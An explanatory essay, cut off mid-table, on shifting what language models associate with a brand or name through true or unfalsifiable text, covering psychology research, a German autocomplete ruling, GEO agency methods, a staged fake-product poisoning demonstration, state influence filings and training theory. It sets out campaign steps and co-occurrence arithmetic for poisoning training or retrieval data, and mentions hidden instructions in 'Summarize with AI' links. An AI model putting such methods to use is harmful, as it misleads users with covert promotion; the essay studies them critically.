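# Shifting what language models associate with a name, without stating anything false

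## Associations, claims and the difference between them

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and in doing so it learns which names, qualities and topics tend to appear together. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. When someone asks an assistant for a reliable dishwasher or a good employment lawyer, the firms it names depend partly on what people have written about them, how often, and alongside which other names and topics.

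Associative seeding means publishing text that pairs a name with a quality or topic, in order to shift what models associate with the name without making a false claim that a fact-checker could test. Anyone with an interest in what models say about the name can do it. Marketing firms sell overlapping services under the name generative engine optimization (GEO), which covers any work to make AI search products name, cite or favour a particular brand or source. Security researchers study related methods as data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves.

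Lies about a product have long-established remedies, such as a newspaper correction or a court-ordered retraction. It is much less clear how either would help with text that contains nothing false.

### Four sentences about a helmet maker

Suppose that a new company called Tarnwick sells bicycle helmets and wants its name to come up when people ask an assistant about helmet safety. An older competitor, Osterby, already has a good reputation for safety. Tarnwick could pay websites to print any of these:

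- A false claim: "Tarnwick helmets came first in the 2025 European impact tests." (They came ninth.)
- A selected truth: "No Tarnwick helmet has ever been recalled." (The company has been selling helmets for eight months.)
- An opinion or ranking: "For city riding we put Tarnwick first and Osterby second."
- A bare mention: "Our guide to helmet safety covers Osterby, Tarnwick and four other makers."

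A fact-checker can refute the false claim by checking the test results. She has to mark the sentence about recalls true, because she searches the recall notices and finds none. She can add that eight months is a short time, but that is an objection to what the sentence leaves out. Such omissions shape what people believe. *The innuendo effect* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske, 2012) found that listeners who hear a purely positive description infer something negative about whatever it omits. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) points out that news can mislead in a similar way without being blatantly false. One of its experiments used headlines that stressed a side detail of an article rather than its main point.

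The checker can establish that the website published the ranking, and perhaps that Tarnwick paid, but not whether Tarnwick deserves first place. That depends on how much weight a rider gives to price, comfort and protection, which no record settles. If the writer had added "after testing forty helmets in our laboratory", the checker could try to find out whether those tests took place. The bare mention gives her even less to check. It is true if the guide exists, and it contains no information about how well a Tarnwick helmet protects anyone's head. But it puts the name a few words away from "safety" and right next to Osterby.

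A proposition is a statement that is true or false. A checkable claim is a proposition that a fact-checker could test against available evidence. All four sentences express propositions, including the last, which expresses a true one about the contents of a guide. Only the sentence about the impact tests makes a checkable claim that is false.

Co-occurrence is the appearance of two words or names in the same sentence, passage or document. An association, in a language model, is the model's tendency to produce or favour one word, name or quality when another is present. Researchers can count co-occurrences in text, but they have to test a model to measure its associations. An association is neither true nor false. If a model tends to bring up Tarnwick whenever a user mentions safe helmets, that tendency may serve the user well or badly, but evidence could not refute it the way the test results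 refute the claim about first place.

### Two routes from a web page to an answer

Published text can affect a model's answers through training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text slightly more likely. A page that mentions Tarnwick beside "safety" contributes a tiny share of that adjustment, and a thousand such pages contribute more. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. This route is slow, because a page published today has no effect until a developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released that model. The effect is also lasting, because deleting the page doesn't change a model that has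 already learned from it.

The other route is retrieval, in which an AI search system (any assistant or search product that writes answers from retrieved pages) fetches web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. When a user asks about helmets, for example, the system runs a search and adds the text of a few pages to the model's input along with the question. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers. A new page can affect answers as soon as the search index includes it, and it stops affecting them when its owner takes it down or the search no longer finds it.

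Evidence about the effects of retrieval is of little use for judging the effects of training, and vice versa. If a researcher publishes a web page favouring a brand on Monday and an AI search product recommends that brand on Thursday, the result is evidence about retrieval but not about training. Commercial assistants often use both at once, so it can be hard to tell which one changed their answers.

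### Associations and propositions in psychology

Psychologists were arguing about pairings and claims well before people could ask chatbots for product recommendations. Their central case is evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something more or less because they have encountered it together with something pleasant or unpleasant. Advertisers rely on it when they put a product next to a popular celebrity. For a long time the standard explanation was that the mind automatically links whatever it encounters together.

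In 2006 Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed a theory of two kinds of learning, which they restated in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (2018). Associative learning registers that two things occurred together, while propositional learning registers how they are related and whether the relation seems to hold. Gawronski and Bodenhausen give the example of someone who often hears that aspirin relieves headaches. That person learns a favorable proposition about aspirin, but may also come to associate aspirin with headaches, which are unpleasant. The proposition and the association would have opposite effects on the person's opinion of aspirin, which gives experimenters a way to separate them.

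In a 2013 study that Gawronski and Bodenhausen describe, Moran and Bar-Anan showed participants neutral stimuli that started or stopped a pleasant or unpleasant sound. When asked for their opinion, participants preferred a stimulus that stopped an unpleasant sound to one that stopped a pleasant sound. But on an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures, they favoured stimuli that had appeared with pleasant sounds, whether those stimuli had started or stopped them. Hu, Gawronski and Balas found the same split in 2017 with pictures of medicines and health conditions. They told participants that each medicine either caused or prevented the condition shown beside it. Participants' considered judgments reflected what they had been told the medicine did, but their quick reactions reflected which condition it had appeared with.

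These results suggest that a pairing can affect people even while they believe a statement that points the other way, but such results do not always hold up. In a third experiment by Hu and colleagues, information about the relation reversed the effect on both measures. Peters and Gawronski (2011) gave participants mostly positive or mostly negative statements about four people, with feedback after each on whether it was correct. Both quick reactions and considered judgments followed the feedback, although the theory predicted that quick reactions would follow the proportion of positive statements regardless. Quick reactions followed the feedback less closely only when the experimenters delayed it, which may mean that a correction works best before an impression becomes fixed. Gawronski and Bodenhausen themselves call the overall evidence "rather mixed".

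Jan De Houwer rejects the first kind of learning altogether. In *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning* (2018), he argues that a pairing changes what people like only once they have formed a proposition about how the paired things are related. The proposition can be as simple as "A co-occurs with B". For example, when a stranger's face repeatedly appears beside a beautiful landscape, the viewer notes that the two occur together. The viewer already believes that things found together tend to share other qualities, and so concludes, perhaps quickly and with little effort, that the stranger is nice. In support, De Houwer cites experiments in which people's liking changed after they merely read that two things would be paired, without ever seeing the pairing.

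Gawronski and Bodenhausen reply that this shows propositions can change liking but leaves open whether something else can too. That seems logically right. But De Houwer's account can also accommodate the results that favour his opponents, since a person may believe both "A stops the noise" and "A goes with the noise", and both beliefs may influence the reaction. Experiments on people have not settled the question.

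Others doubted that the two categories differ in kind. *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose* (Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch, 2006) describes propositions as associations in which order matters. For example, "Tarnwick beats Osterby" and "Osterby beats Tarnwick" link the same elements but mean opposite things. *Are Associative and Propositional Processes Qualitatively Distinct?* (Kruglanski and Dechesne, 2006) examines the claim that propositions have a truth value and associations have none. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory, all knowledge sits in a single network, and the difference is whether learning is sensitive to how two things are related and whether that relation seems true.

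That version of the distinction is the useful one for language models, which also keep everything they learn in one set of numbers. It suggests testing whether a model's behaviour follows what a text asserts about Tarnwick or merely the words that surround the name. The psychological findings cannot replace such a test, because they concern human reactions to sounds, pictures and short statements, and a model may respond to pairings more or less strongly than people do.

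### Innuendo

Daniel Wegner and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on innuendo in 1981, using newspaper headlines that asserted a person's link with wrongdoing, asked about it, or denied it. A question makes no claim that can be refuted, but it can still do damage. According to Kapferer's *Denials*, research has found innuendo less persuasive than direct accusation but still able to leave a negative impression, even when its source had little credibility.

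Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, suggest that people treat a leading question as a kind of evidence because they know the conversational rule that speakers usually have grounds for what they ask. An observer who hears such a question supposes that the questioner must know something, and so infers an accusation that the questioner never stated.

Innuendo may also be harder to correct than a direct claim. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports an experiment in which some readers were told outright that a son was a suspect, while others read an account that only implied his guilt. A later correction helped both groups, but it helped the first group more. *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018) describes University of Exeter research in which news reports that only implied connections were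 enough to make people believe false information. The researchers considered implied theories harder to spot and challenge.

In most of these studies, the implied message was an accusation, which a reader can easily put into words. "Our guide to helmet safety covers Tarnwick" implies something much vaguer, so the innuendo findings apply better to selected truths and pointed questions than to bare mentions of a name.

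### Whether a pairing is already a claim

One objection to seeding without false claims is that the pairing itself implies a claim. Writers have a reason for putting a name beside a quality, and readers know it. Someone who sees Tarnwick next to Osterby in a guide to helmet safety gathers that Tarnwick is a serious name in safe helmets. The text therefore makes a claim without stating it, and that claim may be false. De Houwer's psychological theory supports the objection, because it holds that a pairing changes people's liking only through a proposition.

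A German court decided almost exactly this question about search suggestions. The plaintiffs were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the judgment calls R.S. In May 2010 he typed his name into Google's German site, and autocomplete suggested adding either "Scientology" or "Betrug", the German for fraud. Google's software based such suggestions partly on the number of searches by other users. R.S. said that he had no connection with Scientology and had committed no fraud, and that no search result linked him to either.

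The appeal court in Cologne ruled against R.S., holding that the suggestions meant only that other people had typed these words together, or that the words appeared together on linked pages. Since this was true, the court reasoned, he had to tolerate it.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned the decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that people who search for a name expect the suggested words to have something to do with it, or at least think it possible. Google designs the function to be helpful and favours the combinations that people type most often, and users know from experience that those combinations often reflect something real. The court therefore concluded that the suggestions did mean there was "a factual link" between R.S. and the two terms, in the English wording of *German court orders changes to Google search hints* (Jordans, 2013). On the facts as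 R.S. presented them, which the court had to assume at that stage, this was untrue, and he did not have to tolerate it.

The ruling strongly supports the objection, because the judges found a statement that could be false in two words without a verb. But they derived that statement from users' beliefs about how Google chooses its suggestions, and the same two words in a crossword would not have made it. The statement also did not specify the link, and did not need to, because any link with fraud is damaging. Reading the helmet guide the same way gives "there is a factual link between Tarnwick and helmet safety", which is true of every company that makes helmets, so this approach would not catch a name paired with "safety".

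The BGH also did not require Google to check suggestions for such meanings before showing them. It held that a general duty to check would make the function impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, but that the operator has to act once an affected person reports a violation. It sent the case back to Cologne on that basis. R.S. had good reason to complain, but a company that has paid for a flattering pairing will not, and a competitor such as Osterby would struggle to say what was untrue.

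The objection is right that a pairing often leads to a claim, but the reader can infer that claim without any sentence on the page stating it. De Houwer's own account of the face and the landscape shows how. Tarnwick and Osterby do appear together in a guide to safety, and the reader holds a general belief that things which appear together are usually alike. The reader therefore concludes that Tarnwick helmets are about as safe as Osterby's. If that conclusion is wrong, the fault lies in the reader's general belief, and a fact-checker who goes through the page line by line will find no errors. This is why the definition of associative seeding excludes checkable false claims but not all claims.

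A language model can also turn an association into a claim, because it writes its own sentences. After processing many pages that pair Tarnwick with safety, it might write that "Tarnwick is known for its safety record". Nobody who wrote about Tarnwick made that claim, which can be checked and is probably false for a company eight months old. In a simpler case in 2013, the BGH attributed the link between R.S. and fraud to Google because Google's own program had joined the words.

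## What generative engine optimization firms and their clients do

Companies that want AI search to recommend them can buy help from marketing agencies, public relations firms and software vendors. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) sorts this work into three groups. Content changes add statistics, quotations and sources to web pages. Technical work makes a client's site easy to read for crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Off-site work seeks coverage, reviews and listings on other people's websites, and is the closest of the three to associative seeding.

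GEO firms publish few details of their methods. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, pieced together a typical campaign from four firms' websites and technical blogs. Suppose Tarnwick, the new helmet maker, hires such a firm. The firm uses a language model to write many short texts that resemble questions buyers might ask, such as which helmet is safest for commuting, so that a search is likely to find them. For each text, the model writes a passage meant to move Tarnwick up in the answer. The firm publishes the results on Tarnwick's own site and on outside platforms such as Reddit, choosing platforms that each AI search product tends to cite on the subject. It repeatedly asks the live products the same questions, records whether they name Tarnwick, and adjusts its next batch of text.

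Wen and colleagues treat the two kinds of writing as two quantities to maximise. One is the average similarity between a text and the questions people ask about the topic. The other is the change in the product's rank or exposure when the model is given the text. Neither depends on whether the text is true, so a firm could pursue both with lies or with accurate sentences.

### What agencies advise clients to publish

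Agencies' web pages are advertising, so they are evidence only of what agencies claim and recommend. *7 Reasons Identical AI Prompts Return Different Brands* (2026), by 5WPR, a public relations agency that sells GEO, advises brands to get into comparison posts, roundups, review sites and community threads, next to the terms that describe their category. The agency puts coverage by others ahead of a brand's own pages because, it says, AI search gives more weight to third-party sources. Pachal's *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (2026) reports that public relations teams have started to track which journalists AI cites, and that specialist reporters score higher than big-name outlets.

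A third-party mention can be any of the four kinds of planted text, because the term only describes where the text appears. Listicles, which rank or recommend several products in a category, are easier to classify. "The seven best helmets for commuters" is a ranking. If Tarnwick paid for the article and the website presents it as ordinary content, it is a placement, and readers are wrong about whose opinion they are reading, even though every sentence about helmets may be true.

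A forum comment such as "I switched to Tarnwick last year and feel much safer" looks like an opinion, but it also reports an experience. If a contractor who has never worn the helmet wrote it, the report is a lie. A fact-checker usually can't discover this about an anonymous account, so she can't check the comment any more than she could check a sincere opinion.

Repeated category wording means describing the client in the same terms wherever its name appears, for example "Tarnwick, a helmet safety company". This is little more than a bare mention, but adding "leading" would make it an opinion.

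In *The Co-Citation Multiplier*, Jordan (2026) makes the clearest case for bare mentions. Jordan, who founded the agency Firon Marketing, advises clients to appear in the same sentence, paragraph or passage as the established leaders in their field. In one of his examples, a software company publishes a technical analysis that mentions Salesforce, HubSpot and Microsoft Dynamics, three well-known products for managing customer relationships, and presents its own product as an alternative or a complement. He says each major section of a page should name at least one such leader close to the client, in a neutral and technical tone. The client doesn't have to come out ahead in the comparison. Jordan even suggests that it matters little whether the surrounding text is favourable, though he gives no evidence for this. In effect, he recommends deliberately writing sentences like the one about the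 helmet guide.

Some of what is sold as GEO uses methods other than pairing names with topics. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report about companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend them. An assistant that recommended a company for this reason would be following an instruction, so the recommendation would reveal very little about what the model associates with the company's name.

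### How many mentions it is supposed to take

The industry's theory is that a model forms a lasting link between a brand and a category once the two have appeared together often enough. 5WPR puts the threshold at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 joint appearances in the training data and attributes the figure to an academic study. Below that, the agency says, the model has no dependable link and usually defaults to the market leader. A threshold is useful to anyone who sells mentions because it gives clients a specific quantity to order. The research behind such figures is covered later, with the corpus studies.

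Jordan gives a far smaller number, saying that consistent mentions in five or more authoritative documents lead AI to cite a brand more often within 60 to 90 days of indexing. He bases this on his firm's internal research and concedes that no major model developer has published a threshold.

The two figures probably concern different routes. Sixty to ninety days is enough time for retrieval but usually too short for training. Jordan attributes the effect to what models learn in pretraining, so his figure, even if right, only weakly supports his explanation. 5WPR distinguishes the two routes, treating a brand's history in the training data as one layer and its presence in live search results as another.

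### What the vendors' correlations can show

5WPR's main statistic comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs compared 75,000 brands and found a correlation of 0.664 between a brand's mentions on other websites and its visibility in AI-written search summaries. For backlinks, which are links from other sites to the brand's own, the correlation was 0.218. A correlation of 0 means that two quantities show no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly, so 0.664 is strong.

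However, a larger sample would not show whether mentions cause visibility. Osterby has sold helmets for decades. Cyclists write about it because they own its helmets, magazines review it because their readers have heard of it, and an AI summary may name it for any of these reasons. Tarnwick has few customers, few mentions and little visibility. A survey of thousands of such brands would find a high correlation between mentions and visibility even if buying mentions had no effect. To find out whether it does, someone would have to add mentions for some brands, chosen at random, and leave similar brands alone.

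5WPR also says that mentions track visibility "roughly three times harder than backlinks", which is the ratio of the two correlations. A correlation measures how consistently two things go together across brands, not how much visibility one more mention would add. The ratio therefore doesn't show that one mention adds as much visibility as three links, though a client could easily read it that way.

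Another analysis that 5WPR cites tracked 46 prompts about business software for four months. Of the brands that ChatGPT recommended, 92.7% appeared on pages it cited. Brands on those pages kept their recommendation 75% of the time, compared with 13% for brands that weren't on them. These figures don't establish that getting onto those pages causes ChatGPT to recommend a brand.

A citation may instead result from an association that the model already had. Rijo describes how the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. In 21 of them, ChatGPT's first web search already contained the name of a brand that the user had never typed. Brands named in the searches reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only on the retrieved pages. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the model sometimes starts with a brand and then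 looks for pages about it. If this is common, what a model learned in training could matter a great deal even when it searches the web for every answer.

Visibility is also hard to measure. Vendors such as Profound, Peec AI and Semrush run fixed sets of prompts and log how often each brand comes up. Purcell (2026), in *Marketing to the machines*, cites a test by the research firm SparkToro in which 600 volunteers ran 2,961 prompts. Two runs of the same prompt had less than a one in a hundred chance of returning the same list of brands. If an agency shows a client one answer without its name and another with it a month later, that is therefore very weak evidence that the agency's work had an effect. Averages over many prompts are better evidence, but they still need to be compared with results for brands that didn't buy such services.

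Some of the trade's other techniques look worse. Purcell mentions that Ahrefs tracked 1,885 pages after their owners added schema markup, code that labels a page's contents for machines, and found that their citations in Google's AI summaries fell by 4.6%. A study of about 300,000 domains found no relationship between citations and having an llms.txt file, which is meant to guide AI crawlers. Results like these may be one reason agencies now emphasize outside mentions so heavily, but they don't show that mentions work.

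### The wristband that did not exist

Every 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs a prime-time show exposing companies that mistreat customers. In 2026 one segment was about GEO. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) recounts that an industry insider invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, for CCTV's reporters in one afternoon. He used special software to produce more than ten fake articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). One chatbot credited the wristband with "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors" (The Star, *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, 2026).

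The speed suggests that the systems retrieved the planted text. Its claims were false and easy to check, since anyone who looked for the product would have found that nobody made it. The segment is good evidence that about a dozen web pages could get a nonexistent product into the answers of two AI systems. But the demonstration was staged, and CCTV would have had no segment if the wristband hadn't appeared in the answers.

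It is unclear how far the result extends to text without false claims. Assistants that accept a claim about quantum sensors in a wristband may well accept a listicle that makes modest claims. But the invented specifications gave the assistants details to repeat when a user asked for the best wristband, which a bare mention would not. The wristband also had no real customers or reviewers to contradict the articles, as an actual brand would.

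People in China call the abuse of GEO "poisoning", which Caixin Global explains as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture a consensus. That definition fits the Apollo-9 case well, but it leaves out campaigns that manufacture the same consensus through rankings and mentions without using false information.

### Publishers that sell their place in AI answers

Some publishers that AI search cites often have begun selling that visibility to advertisers. Ponsford (2026), in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*, reported that Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, described two versions of the company's website at an event in Cannes in June. People see the ordinary version, while bots go to a stripped-down one that Time was already using to promote sponsored content.

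Purcell also cites the Press Gazette report's remarks that Axios was meeting partners to explain "why we're currently popping in the LLMs" (large language models) and charging for it. Howard said that Time was also building a data product that it would not publish on the web, which he called "just marketing to the bots". Purcell objects that this is cloaking, giving a search engine's crawler different content from what human visitors get, which Google has penalised since the early 2000s. He has a stake in the matter as co-founder of another publisher, Man of Many. He does not object to serving the same article in two formats, which his own site does.

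Time started serving advertisements to AI agents on 28 July. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) describes them as "brand-verified facts", labelled as sponsored, on the machine-readable pages that Time offers to about 70 agents. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were the first buyers. An advertising-technology executive named Goodhart, quoted in the trade publication Digiday, described the attraction: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses Time's content, called the advertisements deceptive.

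If the facts are accurate, these advertisements are selected truths. "Brand-verified" means that the advertiser vouches for them, and an advertiser has no reason to submit that its helmets ranked ninth. Unlike a placement, the advertisements carry a sponsorship label, but it is on a page that people don't normally read. Someone who asks an assistant about banks will learn of the sponsorship only if the assistant passes the label on. Wen and colleagues warn that GEO in general has this problem, because the promotion enters through the evidence that the model reads and the user gets an answer that doesn't look like advertising.

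Other publishers are moving in the same direction. Digiday's *AI visibility is becoming publishers’ newest currency* names Forbes, Future and The Washington Post alongside Time and Axios, and adds that the tools for measuring this visibility remain inconsistent. *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026) reports that the Daily Mail is running about a dozen GEO tests with brands before it launches an official product in 2027. These examples are good evidence of demand, but the sellers have published little on whether advertisers get what they pay for.

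### What the foreign-agent filings say

Most commercial GEO contracts are private. But in the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires firms that do certain political and publicity work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Department of Justice, where anyone can read them.

Clock Tower X, a company led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Shaw (2025) reports in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that the media company Havas, acting for the State of Israel, would pay it $6 million for work until the end of the year on a campaign to combat antisemitism. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract, which includes "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the model family behind ChatGPT. The contract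 also provides for search-optimization software to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives".

The $6 million pays for more than influencing chatbots. The same contract covers at least 100 original videos, graphics and other pieces a month, 5,000 variants of them, and 50 million paid impressions, mostly for young people on platforms such as TikTok. It is also unclear from the phrase about GPT how the websites are meant to work. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) took it to mean creating new data for models to train on, but the new websites could just as well be meant for chatbots to retrieve when they answer questions.

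In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an update that lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in total. The update describes this as "Digital Advertising", again gives the purpose as combating antisemitism, and does not mention AI.

Firms must also file samples of what they publish. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an article from the website Allyvia. The article argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would fit the Trump administration's preference for dealing directly with individual allies. It is mostly opinion, supported by some statements about past policy. An attached notice discloses that Clock Tower X distributes the article on behalf of the State of Israel.

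The filings do not show that any of this changed a model's answers. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counted at least 11 such sites. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using them to influence chatbots, and described this as correcting false claims. Its reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. This is evidence against a large effect through retrieval, but a model can draw on a page without citing it, and the reporters' test prompts would miss small shifts in wording.

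A later filing contains a sentence much closer to a selected truth. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* attributes the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy to Israel. The site's article *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza. If court records confirm this, a fact-checker has to mark it true, but the absence of a verdict does not settle whether anyone committed a crime, just as eight months without a recall does not settle whether a helmet is safe. The article does mention the arrest warrants, so it doesn't leave out the other side entirely. What an assistant would take from the article depends on whether the model keeps that context or only the opening statement.

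## Theory: how training turns co-occurrence into association

GEO agencies tell clients that a model links a brand to a category once the two have appeared together often enough. Theory supports this general idea because of the task that developers use to train language models, but it doesn't support any particular number of appearances.

### Why prediction favours pairings

In pretraining, a model processes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Training reduces this loss, and over many texts the average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. So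 if "reliable" follows mentions of Tarnwick more often than mentions of other companies, a model that has learned this will have a lower loss than one that hasn't.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, or even on whether it asserts a link. For example, the helmet guide only mentions Tarnwick: "Our guide to helmet safety covers Osterby, Tarnwick and four other makers." The next word after "Osterby" is "Tarnwick", so the adjustment makes that name slightly more likely after words such as "helmet", "safety" and "Osterby". A false sentence about impact tests would cause the same kind of adjustment. Truth can matter indirectly, because true statements on different pages tend to agree, so learning one helps a model predict the others. But this only helps where many pages discuss the same point, and very few will discuss whether Tarnwick belongs in a guide.

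### Measuring a pairing

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log2 [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the two words are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), and PMI is 0. Each additional bit of PMI means the words occur together twice as often relative to chance.

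Suppose that in a collection of 1,000,000 documents, Tarnwick appears in 1,000, "reliable" appears in 10,000, and both appear in 10. Since 1% of all documents contain "reliable", we would expect 10 of the 1,000 Tarnwick documents to contain it by chance, so PMI is 0. Tarnwick then pays for 90 more documents that contain both words. Tarnwick now appears in 1,090 documents, "reliable" appears in 10,090, and both appear in 100. The share of Tarnwick documents that contain "reliable" has risen from 1% to about 9.2%. PMI has risen to about 3.2 bits, which means the two words occur together about nine times as often as they would by chance.

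None of the 90 documents has to contain anything false. "Tarnwick is one of six makers in our guide to reliable helmets" counts as a co-occurrence of "Tarnwick" and "reliable", as do the question "Is Tarnwick reliable?" and the criticism "Tarnwick helmets are not reliable".

The same purchase would have much less effect on an established name. If Osterby appeared in 20,000 of the original documents, and alongside "reliable" in 200 of them, 90 more would raise its share from 1% to about 1.4% and its PMI to about 0.5 bits. A new brand's associations are far easier to shift than an old one's by this measure, although PMI is known for giving rare words high scores on little evidence.

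PMI describes text, and it helps explain models only if they learn something similar. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that one popular method, a version of word2vec, learns almost exactly this quantity. The method represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and has a second vector for when the word appears in the context of another. The training program collects pairs of words that occur within a few words of each other, and for each real pair it draws k random ones. It then adjusts the vectors so that their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is high for real pairs and low for random pairs.

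Levy and Goldberg worked out where these two pressures balance for a single word w and context c. The number of times the pair occurs in the text pushes the dot product up. The number of times the program would draw the pair at random, which depends on how common each word is, pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The program never calculates PMI, but the vectors end up storing each pair's PMI minus a fixed constant. This is exact only if the vectors have enough entries to fit every pair independently. On English Wikipedia, vectors with 1,000 entries came within 8% of the best possible value of the training objective. With fewer entries, training fits frequent pairs more accurately than infrequent ones, such as those containing a rare name like Tarnwick.

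### How much of this holds for transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current assistants, predicts from the whole preceding passage rather than from a table of counts, so in principle it can treat "reliable" and "not reliable" differently. The worked example therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but not how far.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) extends the older analysis to models that predict the next word. It splits the scores a trained model gives to possible next words into two parts. One part captures how often each word follows each context. The other, which comes to dominate, captures only whether the word ever follows that context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show that the pattern of which words ever follow which contexts is enough to organise words by meaning, and that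 the broadest distinctions emerge first. In a toy set of sentences about organisms, the main distinction separated plants from animals, and finer ones separated mammals from other animals.

If this carries over to brands, a name that appears after the same phrases as Osterby should end up with a similar representation, which is roughly what Jordan's agency promises its clients. But the mathematics assumes that the representation of each context can be adjusted freely, leaving out how a transformer computes it, and describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. Training is far from that limit for a name that appears on a few hundred pages out of billions.

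A more realistic analysis comes from Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They proved that early in training, the weights of a simplified transformer stay close to combinations of three statistics of the text:

- how often one word directly follows another;
- how similar the words are that come just before two given words, which indicates whether the two are interchangeable;
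- how often one word appears anywhere earlier in a passage that leads up to another, as "pond" does before "fish".

They checked this on a three-layer model trained on simple stories. After 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights (1 means they point in the same direction) was still above 0.7. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model with a more standard design, the match was very close early in training, but the model gradually drifted away from these statistics as it learned things they don't capture.

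Unlike PMI, the first and third statistics depend on word order, so seeding "Tarnwick is reliable" trains a different prediction from seeding "a reliable maker is Tarnwick". All three give more weight to common words, so seeded pairings with a rare name begin with very little influence.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, observed a similar drift. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, in which a word such as "book" had one token in descriptions of the scene and an unrelated one in speech, so the models had to learn that the two went together. At first, the models best linked the words whose two tokens co-occurred most often. Later, co-occurrence explained less of the difference in link strength between words, even as the links kept getting stronger. The LSTM, an older type of network, barely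 learned the links, and its results continued to depend on co-occurrence.

These studies mostly compare training-data statistics with what models learned. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead took a model partway through pretraining, edited documents in the next batch of data, for example to change which names occurred together, and repeated that part of the training. Their results support a causal link between co-occurrence and the facts a model can recall, but also show that co-occurrence is not the only cause.

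It is unclear which stage applies to a new brand. A model that has processed billions of pages is late in its training overall, but it may have processed the name Tarnwick only a few hundred times. What it has learned about the name could still be close to a set of counts, though none of this work tests this.

### Andoria, Copperton and the word "not"

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether a model learns what a text asserts or only which words appear together. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

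They then presented these facts in two kinds of text. The "narrative" text states each fact outright in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The "referencing" text conveys it indirectly. One version lists four cities with a colour for each, including Copperton in green, and ends by saying that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. Other versions pose a multiple-choice question and give the letter of the right answer. To predict "green" or "C", a model has to use the fact that Copperton is the capital rather than just produce the city that goes with Andoria.

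Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on each kind of text and measured two ratios. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right city by that of another city after the same words:

p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Northbridge" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

The negation ratio keeps the city and changes the sentence:

p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

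A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both the comparison ratio and the negation ratio. After narrative training, the comparison ratio was high, but the negation ratio was close to 1. The models had learned to associate Copperton with Andoria and its capital, but were about as likely to write "Copperton" after "is not" as after "is". After referencing training, both ratios were clearly above 1.

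The models then answered simple questions, which asked directly for the city or animal, and reverse questions, such as which city is famous for its lion. Indirect questions, such as which of two cities' animals runs faster, required common knowledge. Two-hop questions, such as "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?", required combining two facts.

| Model and training text | Simple | Reverse | Indirect | Two-hop |
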